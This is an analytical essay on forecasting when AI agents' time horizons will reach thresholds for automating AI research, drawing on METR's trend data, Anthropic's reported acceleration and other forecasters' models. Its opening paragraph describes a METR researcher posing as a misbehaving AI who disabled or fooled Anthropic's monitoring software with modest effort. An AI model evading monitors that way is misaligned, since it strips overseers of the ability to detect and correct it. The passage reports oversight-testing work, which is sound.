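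Much depends on whether AI agents' stealth continues to lag behind their other skills. Known incidents are poor evidence about this because they exclude any agent that hid successfully. A METR researcher tested the monitoring instead, spending three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. If the monitors had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

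### Choosing a value for the gap

The estimates of g overlap, so a forecaster should not add them together. A maintainer may reject a model's code because the model lacked an insider's knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index reflects both messy work and weak skills. A forecaster would do better to start with the estimate from the comparison closest to the dangerous work and adjust it.

For automated research inside an AI company, that comparison is probably the maintainer study, which gave 1.6 to 2.4. Feedback and newer models should reduce the gap, but missing context could increase it. A central value of 1.5 seems reasonable, with an 80% credible interval from −0.5 to 3.5. The lower end allows for weak elicitation or hidden ability, and the upper end for projects that rely heavily on insiders' knowledge. These numbers are judgments, and another forecaster could defend a central value of 0.5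 or 2.5.

If the threshold is one working month (167 hours), the present horizon is 40 hours and the doubling time is 4 months, the wait without the correction is 8 months. With g at 1.5, the wait is 14 months, and the interval for g alone gives a range of 6 to 22 months.

If the gap is closing, g shrinks during the wait. Let it fall by c doublings a month. The wait is then

months to crossing = D × (log2(H*/H0) + g) / (1 + c × D)

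as long as g has not reached its final value before the crossing. With c at 0.1, the 14 months become 10. The Remote Labor Index suggests that c could be higher than that, but part of its rise probably comes from better design and media skills, which automated research hardly needs.

A developer can estimate g better than an outsider can. It could give the model 40 jobs that its staff have already finished, similar in length to the test tasks, with the same instructions and feedback that a new colleague would get. Reviewers who don't know who did the work would judge the results. With a success rate near 50% and β at 0.6, 40 jobs would give a 95% confidence interval for g of about plus or minus 1.5 doublings, or 6 months at the current pace. Halving that error would take 160 jobs. Repeating the exercise with each new model would show whether the gap is closing.

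## Projecting the trend and allowing for breaks

Once a forecaster has settled the threshold, the present horizon and the gap between tests and real work, the date depends on the doubling time D. Analysts using METR's data have reached estimates of D from 3 to 7 months, which differ mainly because the analysts include different models. Suppose the threshold is a 50% horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) and the best models are at 40 hours. The threshold is 50 times the present horizon, so 5.6 doublings remain. They would take 17 months if D is 3 months and 39 months if D is 7 months.

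### Fitting the doubling time

METR fits its trend line by least squares. If model i came out in month t_i with a horizon of h_i, the line is

log2(h_i) = a + b × t_i + error

The slope b is the number of doublings per month, so D = 1/b. When n models are spread evenly over a window of T months, the standard error of b is roughly

s × √12 / (T × √n)

where s is the typical distance of a model from the line, in doublings. Halving the window halves both T and n, which makes the error about 2.8 times larger. But a long window can include years of slower progress that have already ended.

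Kwa and colleagues chose the long window, 2019 to early 2025, and estimated a doubling time of about 7 months. They noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every 3 to 5 months, but they had data from only six models. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, reports a doubling about every 4 months for models from 2024 and 2025, and every 3 months for models from 2025 alone. *The Customer Is the Builder* finds 129 days for the period since 2023, and Kinniment and colleagues put the figure at 3.6 months in METR's November update. Horizons grow 3.3-fold a year if they double every 7 months, and about tenfold if they double every 3.5 months.

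The table shows when the 5.6 doublings would be complete under each estimate, counting from the start of December 2026. The ranges in brackets use the ends of each 95% interval.

| Models included | Doubling time | Wait | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 months (5.5 to 7.9) | 38 months (31 to 44) | February 2030 (June 2029 to August 2030) |
| Time Horizon 1.1 suite, up to December 2025 | 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1) | 24 months (21 to 29) | December 2028 (August 2028 to April 2029) |
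| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 20 months | August 2028 |
| 2025 only | 3 months | 17 months | April 2028 |

The intervals in the first two rows don't overlap. Each assumes a single straight line through the whole window, so neither allows for having picked the wrong window. The interval of 3.7 to 5.1 is a Bayesian credible interval from Moss's reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. It treats the human task times as exact and the pace as constant, so a forecaster's own credible interval for D should be wider.

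A rough check supports the recent figures. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, has a corrected horizon of 4 hours 53 minutes, and the best models METR measured in autumn 2026 had horizons of about 40 hours. The horizon therefore doubled 3.0 times in ten to twelve months, or once every 3.3 to 4.0 months, although the two measurements come from different task suites. This makes about 4 months a sensible starting estimate for the current doubling time. The 7-month figure is still useful as an estimate of the pace that might return if whatever sped up progress in 2024 runs out.

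### Straight lines and curves

A constant doubling time means exponential growth, which is a straight line on the logarithmic plot:

log2 H(t) = log2 H0 + t/D

Faster-than-exponential growth bends the line upwards. The simplest version adds a squared term, so the number of doublings per month rises steadily:

log2 H(t) = log2 H0 + t/D + c × t²

A power law, log2 H(t) = a + b × t^k, is straight when k is 1 and bends upwards when k is above 1. A hyperbolic curve, H(t) = H0 × T/(T − t), bends so sharply that the horizon becomes infinite at time T.

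If each doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took, n doublings take

D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

months, where D is the length of the first. With D at 4 months and r at 0.9, the 5.6 doublings take 18 months instead of 22. For a much higher threshold of 125 working years, 12.6 doublings away, the same assumption cuts the wait from 50 months to 29. The shape of the curve matters much more for distant thresholds than for near ones.

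METR defends the exponential trend, a straight line on a log scale, because it fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because growth in horizons has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

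Moss tested the question on the newer suite, with models up to GPT-5.2. The analysis estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, then lets ability follow one of four shapes over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a curve that levels off. All four fitted the results about equally well. They gave these dates for a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals:

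| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

These forecasts are outdated because they leave out every model released in 2026, but the differences between them still matter. The straight line and the quadratic give dates 10 months apart for the nearer threshold and 31 months apart for the further one. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

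A METR researcher replied that the older results, back to 2019, would rule out some of these shapes and leave the straight line and a slightly bent power law. Moss added the older models and found that the shapes still fitted about equally well, though the early models create a visible kink in the trend that no smooth curve fits well.

Such different curves can fit the same points because the gaps between them are smaller than the measurement error. Suppose progress sped up over two years from one doubling of the horizon every 8 months to one every 4. The horizon would grow by 4.5 doublings, and the best straight line through that curve would be off by at most 0.19 of a doubling, or 14%. Measurement error on a single model is often a factor of two, which completely hides a bend of that size. If the curve kept bending in the same way for two more years, the true horizon would then be nine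 times as long as the straight line predicted.

The choice therefore depends on arguments about how AI learns. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026) gives the usual case for an upward bend. An AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. A reader objected that a junior developer who is good at multi-week tasks can't necessarily lead a multi-year project of a million lines of code. The objection has some force, but a junior developer improves over years by working on one project at a time, while AI developers can train a model on many long projects at once. A forecaster could reasonably give the straight line and the upward bends equal weight.

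### Does "exponential" mean anything here?

If ability has no scale with equal units, as Lewis argues, then "exponential" and "accelerating" have no fixed meaning when applied to it. On METR's suite, each gain of 6 percentage points in total score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. The same models' progress is therefore roughly linear when plotted as a score and exponential when plotted in hours.

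Lewis also points out that, if the hours are taken literally, the rise in the horizon from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that the horizon grows exponentially because the time a person needs rises very steeply as a task gets harder for them.

One reply is that human time does provide a scale. An hour of work is the same length in every test, zero hours means no work, and employers pay for labour by the hour. The claim that the horizon doubles every 4 months is therefore meaningful as a statement about task length, even if the same claim about ability is not.

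The choice of units also matters less for a crossing date than it seems to. If the horizon passes 2,000 hours in August 2028, its logarithm passes the logarithm of 2,000 in the same month, and any other scale that preserves the order of the models gives the same date. But the units do matter when the forecaster extends the trend, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. Lewis's objection then becomes the problem Moss found, that past results don't determine which curve to extend, even when the horizon is measured in human time.

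Lewis worries more specifically that the speed-up in 2024 may come from METR's mix of tasks. The shortest quarter of the tasks are single steps, and most of the rest are longer jobs that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Steady progress would look faster once the best models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, which happened at about the time of the apparent speed-up. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, also shows a speed-up in 2024. But many new reasoning benchmarks appeared that year, just as companies began training models to reason, so the index may be similarly distorted.

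If Lewis is right, a forecaster can still use the recent doubling time, because all the tasks that matter now are long. But the 2024 speed-up would be weaker evidence that the pace of AI progress can suddenly double.

### How a break changes the date

Suppose the doubling time is D1 now and changes to D2 after s months. With n doublings to go, the wait becomes

s + D2 × (n − s/D1)

as long as the break comes before the crossing. With 5.6 doublings to go and D1 at 4 months, the wait without a break is 22 months. If D falls to 2 months after half a year, the wait is 14 months. If it rises to 7 instead, the wait is 35. When the same breaks come after a full year, the waits are 17 and 30 months. Slowing down to 7 months moves the date further than speeding up to 2 does, so the possibility of breaks stretches the late side of the forecast more than the early side.

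If a single unusually strong model has a horizon one doubling above the trend, and progress then continues from there at the old pace, the crossing comes only one doubling time earlier.

### AI speeding up AI research

Better models can help researchers build still better models, which would shorten D. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed public evidence that this has begun. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

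METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence that progress has sped up is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. METR also notes that the strongest models are close to the maximum score on many of Anthropic's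 benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI causes most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

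Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers speed up. Even with full access, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine the hidden evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

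Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The estimate of 2 is best treated as an informed judgement by people who saw more than they could publish, and its wide range of 1.3 to 3 is justified.

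If a doubled pace on AECI halves the doubling time of the horizon, then D falls from 4.3 months to about 2.2, and the 5.6 doublings take 12 months. A factor of 1.3 gives 19 months, and a factor of 3 gives 8. The measured horizons have sped up by a factor of only 1.2, from a doubling time of 4.3 months to 3.6 in METR's November update. This may be partly because the horizons come from public models by several companies, while AECI also includes Anthropic's unreleased ones. Applying the full factor of 2 to the whole industry's trend goes beyond the horizon data.

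#### How much faster researchers work

Evidence about researchers' productivity points in the same direction but varies widely. Cotra argues that an overall doubling would require researchers to work four to nine times as fast, and probably more by now. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate is a factor of 10, and Anthropic's staff have informally reported about 12. A factor of 10 means that a researcher does ten days' work in a day, which helps a company far more than hiring ten times as many people would.

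Kwa (2026) gets a lower bound from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions or conclusion. The formula based on Demirer and colleagues' data on public releases would give a gain of only 26%, though it may understate the effect on research inside a company.

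In spring 2026, Todd thought AI had made researchers only about 1.6 times as productive, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's estimate was well above both.

#### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

A one-time doubling of the pace would shorten the doubling time, D, but leave the trend exponential. If the pace kept accelerating, growth would become faster than exponential. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

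In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Progress keeps accelerating, even with a fixed amount of computing power, if each round brings a larger improvement than the last, but the effect fades if the improvements get smaller.

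Davidson thinks the link from better models to more labour is much stronger than it seemed before METR's report. The link from labour to research effort is more doubtful, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Some economists expected a shortage of computing power to cancel out almost any gain in labour. But progress at Anthropic roughly doubled when labour accelerated and compute growth did not, which is strong evidence against that view. The shortage could still limit progress later, particularly if some discoveries only work in models trained at a larger scale. Davidson found the last link, from effort to better models, slightly stronger than expected.

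Davidson concludes that continued acceleration has become more likely but could still go either way, and is less confident in it than the AI Futures Project is. Even without continued acceleration, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. A forecaster should therefore treat a shorter doubling time as much more probable than one that keeps shrinking indefinitely.

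### Gains from reinforcement learning running out

Companies can increase their use of reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing power, but only for a while. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 1% to 50% does fifty times as much of it, on top of any growth in the total, but can't repeat that increase. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total, and D should lengthen.

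*METR Time Horizons* made this argument in early 2026. It estimated that the rapid growth probably could not last much more than another year, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, possibly with a full return to 7-month doublings in 2027. The earlier gains would remain after a slowdown, so two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every 7 months.

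By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared in the 50% horizons, which were still doubling every 3.6 months. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* saw signs of it in the 80% horizons, which seemed to rise quickly until OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and then return to their earlier slope. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because a few failures on easy tasks can shift the 80% horizons. The prediction for 2027 is still unresolved.

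The same mechanism could explain Anthropic's acceleration even if AI assistance contributed little. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the industry's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models that year. Anthropic's public models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had caused a second speed-up, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's pace seems to have doubled once. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

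This explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR allows that other factors contributed in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's view that AI is mainly responsible now, but the evidence for that view is redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's new pace should stay constant for a time and then slow, whereas if AI is driving it, the pace should hold or increase as models improve. Until more models are released, it would be reasonable to give nostalgebraist's explanation perhaps a one in four chance of accounting for most of the change in pace.

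### Slower growth in computing power

Training compute has grown three- to fourfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* argues that continuing at this pace beyond 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so compute growth would slow, and AI progress would slow with it.

In the earlier example, a developer's compute and efficiency both triple every year, for a ninefold annual gain. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold, the annual gain falls to 4.5-fold. Progress on a logarithmic scale is then 68% as fast as before, and a doubling time D of 4 months lengthens to 5.8 months. Efficiency gains would probably slow too, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. If they dropped from threefold to twofold a year, the annual gain would be threefold, progress would be half as fast as in the original example, and D would be 8 months.

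The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. If D is about 4 months, the remaining 5.6 doublings bring the crossing in late 2028, before a slowdown that starts around 2030 can affect it. If D is 7 months, the crossing comes in 2030, and the slowdown could delay any higher threshold by years. The forecast may therefore have two peaks, one during the rapid build-up of computing power and a later, flatter one in case the build-up ends before the crossing.

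Shortages could begin sooner. Todd reported in spring 2026 that the rental price of AI chips had risen about 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% annually. But the increase could mean either that computing power is holding back research or that AI agents have become so useful that companies will pay more to run them.

METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which suggests that progress depends on compute less closely than many forecasters assumed. *METR Time Horizons* had reached a similar conclusion from the gains of 2024 and 2025. Compute growth did not fall sharply in the period either finding covers, so neither shows how such a fall would affect progress.

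### A deliberate slowdown

Governments or companies could also choose to slow AI development. AP (2026) reported METR's finding amid calls for a slowdown. If progress continues at a fraction f of its normal pace for L months before the crossing, the date moves back by

L × (1 − f)

months. Half a year at half speed delays the crossing by 3 months, and a complete stop of one year delays it by 12.

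Several things would make the actual delay shorter. If only the leading company stops and the next one is 3 months behind, the industry's crossing date moves by 3 months at most. If companies stop training large models but keep looking for better methods, they will make up part of the lost time by using those methods when training resumes. An agreement that covered all the leading companies and limited their research would delay the crossing much longer than a pause in training at one of them.

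A pause in releases alone would not delay automated research, since a company can keep using its best model internally. But it could mislead forecasters by making the published trend appear to slow when nothing inside the companies had changed. If the doubling time D is 4 months, holding each new model back for an extra 4 months makes the best public horizon one doubling too short.

A slowdown also barely changes the earliest possible dates. Negotiations take time, and an agreement that takes effect in a year can't delay a crossing that happens in ten months. If a forecaster sees a 20% chance of an agreement that adds 12 months, the average date moves back by 2.4 months, but most of that change comes from late dates moving even later.

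### Telling a break from noise

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared to represent six months of progress on AECI in two months. Todd considered four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat, a general improvement in agents' skills, and AI speeding up research. Todd thought the first two were most likely, and proposed checking whether the next one or two major releases were also above the trend.

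Later models made a pure fluke less likely. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old pace, but that Anthropic's internal models do not. As more models arrived, the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the points well. That would still be a real break, though a smaller one. A forecaster who ignored the jump would overestimate how quickly later models will improve.

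The standard error of a slope shows how many models it takes to detect a break. For n new models released Δ months apart, it is

(s/Δ) × √(12/(n³ − n))

A test at the usual 95% level detects a change four times out of five when the old and new slopes differ by about 2.8 standard errors. The table assumes one new leading model a month, a known earlier doubling time of 4 months, and two levels of scatter around the trend.

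| Change in pace | Models needed if typical scatter is a factor of 1.4 | Models needed if typical scatter is a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles (D falls from 4 months to 2) | 8 | 12 |
| Rises 1.4-fold (D falls from 4 months to 2.9) | 14 | 22 |

Releasing more models in the same period helps only a little. With the lower scatter, detecting a doubled pace takes 5 models over 8 months if one is released every two months, and 8 models over 7 months if releases are more frequent. The models also have to be independent. dprkay suspects that two of the internal models on METR's graph are versions of public ones, with the same initial training. The versions in each pair differ by only about three weeks of progress at the new pace, so a pair adds little more information than one model would.

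Using scores alone, we may detect a change in the trend too late for it to be useful. If scores scatter around the trend by a factor of 2, it takes 12 models over 11 months to establish that the doubling time has fallen from 4 months to 2. By then the horizon has doubled 5.5 times, enough to go from 40 hours to almost a working year.

A developer can get an earlier answer by looking for the cause. If AI is speeding up research, researchers should finish projects randomly assigned to the newest model faster than those assigned to the previous one, and the developer should find improvements to its training methods more quickly without adding staff or computing power. If reinforcement learning is responsible, the gains should shrink once its share of training compute stops rising. Developers already have most of these numbers, but outside forecasters usually have to wait for the next models.

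## Combining the errors into one range

The threshold, the present horizon, the gap between tests and real work, and the doubling time all have errors, which a forecaster has to combine into one credible interval for the crossing date. Adding up the worst cases would make the range too wide, because the four inputs are unlikely to all be badly wrong in the same direction. Reporting only the easiest error to calculate would make it much too narrow.

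### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose the present horizon H0 is 40 hours, the threshold H* is 2,000 hours and the doubling time D is 4 months. The horizon must then double log2(2,000/40) = 5.64 times to reach the threshold, so the central estimate of the wait is 5.64 × 4 = 22.6 months. If the wait starts at the beginning of December 2026, this estimate has the horizon reaching the threshold in October 2028.

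The 2,000-hour threshold is a test horizon that already includes an expected gap of 1.5 doublings between tests and real work. It therefore corresponds to a real-world project of about 700 hours, or a little over four working months. If the threshold were instead 2,000 hours of real work, the required test horizon would be 1.5 doublings longer and the forecast date 6 months later.

Each input also needs a standard deviation, which measures the typical size of its error. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the centre. The example uses these values:

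- Measurement has a standard deviation of 1 doubling, so H0 probably lies between 20 and 80 hours.
- The threshold has 2 doublings, which puts H* between 500 and 8,000 hours, or between three working months and four working years.
- The real-world gap has 1.5 doublings, close to the 80% interval of −0.5 to 3.5 suggested earlier.
- The doubling time has 20%, which puts D between 3.2 and 4.8 months.

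Multiplying the first three by D, and taking 20% of the 22.6-month wait for the fourth, gives the errors in months. If they are independent, their squares add:

σ² = 4² × (1² + 2² + 1.5²) + (0.2 × 22.6)² ≈ 136

The combined standard deviation σ is the square root, 11.7 months.

| Source of error | Standard deviation | In months | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2 doublings | 8 | 47% |
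| Real-world gap | 1.5 doublings | 6 | 26% |
| Doubling time | 20% | 4.5 | 15% |
| Measurement | 1 doubling | 4 | 12% |
| Combined | | 11.7 | 100% |

The four errors sum to 22.5 months, but their combined error is about half that because independent errors partly cancel. In a normal distribution, the middle 80% extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the centre. The 80% range is therefore about 8 to 38 months, or August 2027 to early 2030. The 5th percentile is about 3 months.

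There is a roughly 3% chance that a model has already passed the threshold, which is the part of the distribution below zero. This is a slight overestimate, because an error in the doubling time can't move a crossing from the future into the past. Without that error, the chance is about 2%. A simulation can avoid the approximation by drawing random values for the number of doublings and for D, multiplying them, and repeating this thousands of times. It gives almost the same 80% range, but a 5th percentile of 4 to 5 months.

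The shares of the variance show where more work would help. Measuring H0 perfectly would narrow the 80% range only from 30 months to 28. Settling the threshold would narrow it to 22 months and take no computing power, though people would have to agree on what the threshold should be.

### Adding a lasting change of pace

The 20% error in D covers uncertainty about the recent pace, but not the chance that the pace changes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that D halves to 2 months and a 20% chance that it doubles to 8, in both cases from now on. D would halve if METR's estimate for Anthropic held for the whole industry, and it would double if computing power and efficiency both grew more slowly, as in the earlier example.

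| | Without a change of pace | With a change of pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 3 months | 3 months |
| 10th percentile | 8 months | 6 months |
| Median | 23 months | 22 months |
| 90th percentile | 38 months | 48 months |
| Chance of crossing within 12 months | 18% | 23% |

The 80% range is now about 6 to 48 months, from June 2027 to the end of 2030. The late end moves much further than the early end because halving D takes 11 months off the central wait, while doubling it adds 23. The median hardly changes, so a forecast that gave only the median would not show that the pace could change.

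### Errors that move together

Adding squares is correct only for independent errors, and some of these have common causes. If a few lucky passes inflate the latest model's measured horizon, they make H0 too high and also make the trend look steeper, so both errors bring the forecast forward. For two errors with standard deviations σ1 and σ2 (in months) and correlation ρ, the variance gains an extra term:

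2 × ρ × σ1 × σ2

A correlation of 0.5 between the errors in measurement and doubling time raises the combined standard deviation only slightly, from 11.7 to 12.4 months. A forecaster's general outlook could have a much larger effect, because someone who underestimates AI may set the threshold too high, expect too large a gap, mark down the latest measurement and expect slower progress. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation rises to 17.9 months, and the chance that a model has already passed the threshold rises from about 3% to 10%.

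Errors can also cancel. If a forecaster sets H* on the same scale as H0, and the human times on that scale are all too long, both will be too high. If the errors in H0 and H* have a correlation of 0.5 for this reason, the standard deviation falls to 10.2 months, and the 80% range without a change of pace narrows to about 9 to 36 months.

### How narrow a bootstrap interval is

Kwa and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9%. If that were the only error in the example, the 80% range would be 20 to 25 months, about a sixth as wide as the range from all four sources. Resampling tasks also captures some of the error in H0, but even if it captured all of that error, the range would be 17 to 28 months.

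Resampling can't measure the two largest errors in the example, those in the threshold and the real-world gap, because they concern tasks that are not in the test suite. Repeating every test a thousand times would leave both unchanged, so a forecaster has to estimate their size by judgment. This makes the full range less objective than the bootstrap interval, but leaving these errors out would mean assuming they are zero.

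### How the AI Futures Model produces a range

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a much more detailed model from the AI Futures Project. It replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the group published in April 2025. The worked example fixes D at the start, but the AI Futures Model simulates the research itself. In the simulation, AI gradually takes over coding and then the choice of experiments, which speeds up research and produces better models sooner.

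Each forecaster gives a distribution for every uncertain input, such as how much AI speeds up coding today or how quickly its research judgment is improving. In each run, the computer draws one value from each distribution, simulates the future those values imply and records when AI reaches each milestone. The dates from many runs form the forecast. Lifland and colleagues each choose how much weight the model gives to time horizons, coding uplift and revenue when setting the threshold for an Automated Coder.

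Forecasters then adjust the output by hand, since a simulation can't account for mistakes in its own structure. In August 2026, Lifland moved the dates for an Automated Coder later to allow for unknown errors in the model. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%, and also lowered the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

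In the final August forecasts, the 10th percentile for an Automated Coder was January 2027 for Kokotajlo and Halstead and June 2027 for Lifland, only five months apart. The late ends of their ranges were forty years apart. The worked example has a shorter late tail because it leaves out the possibility that progress nearly stops. A forecaster who takes such a stall seriously should add it as a separate case rather than increase the standard deviation, which would also make very early dates more likely.

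### The November update

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had to incorporate METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Arithmetic gives about the same figure. Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, an increase of 0.9 times the old rate. Attributing 80% of that increase to AI gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

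The group did not change the input distributions but kept only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can do the whole job of the best human researchers, was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months raises the excess over 1 from 0.2 to 0.7, which is a doubling every 3.3 months, and most of the runs that matched only the November figure had been accelerating faster than that.

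Filtering is a sound way to learn from evidence, but its result is only as certain as the number the runs have to match. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall factor gives a speed-up from AI of 1.2 to 2.6. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the AI Futures Project notes that a published curve supports the overall factor of 1.9, but there is much less public evidence for the 80% share and the 1.7 speed-up from AI. The filter also left only runs with unusual combinations of inputs, because in August even the group's most aggressive distribution had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

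In the worked example, the forecast changes much more if the forecaster treats such evidence as certain. Before any new evidence, D has a 20% chance of halving, and the chance of a crossing within 12 months is 23%. If a report proves that D has halved, the forecaster keeps only the runs in which it halves, and the chance of a crossing rises to 55%. If the report is instead only three times as likely to appear when D has halved as when it hasn't, the forecaster accounts for that doubt by keeping all the runs and giving three times as much weight to those in which D halves. The probability that D has halved then rises from 20% to 43%, and the chance of a crossing within 12 months rises to 32%.

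Lifland and colleagues also used several simpler methods:

| Method | Median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in software research uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
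| Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model, if progress keeps accelerating with fixed computing power | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

Two methods have a pair of dates because each depends on a further choice. For research judgment, the date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. For uplift per index point, the date is December if staff reports of past uplift are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and all the speed-up has come since. Most of the simple methods leave out further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, which would make their dates too late. The method that uses staff reports could instead give a date that is too early, because staff may overstate how much AI helps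 them.

The six medians span about a year and a half, which is narrower than the 80% range of any careful forecast of a single date. They are not independent, because several rely on evidence from Anthropic over the same few months. If the company's recent acceleration has a temporary cause, most of the dates are too early for that same reason.

All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The worked example, which allows for a possible change of pace, gives a 26% chance that AI will cross the example's own threshold, a project of about four months, before 2028. That threshold is probably less demanding than replacing the best researchers, so the real difference in outlook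 is larger than the difference between these percentages.

### Forecasters who expect later dates

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) estimates when AI will automate AI research, using a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with deliberately conservative assumptions. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at their early 2026 rates, the median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032. Even so, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035.

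METR published this model in February 2026, nine months before its report on Anthropic. A rough way to update it is to assume the whole industry moves at twice the pace the model allowed for. The six years left until late 2032 would then shrink to three, which puts the median at the end of 2029, still almost three years after February 2027. The two models' milestones differ, but both involve AI doing nearly all AI research, so most of the difference must come from the models' assumptions.

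In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

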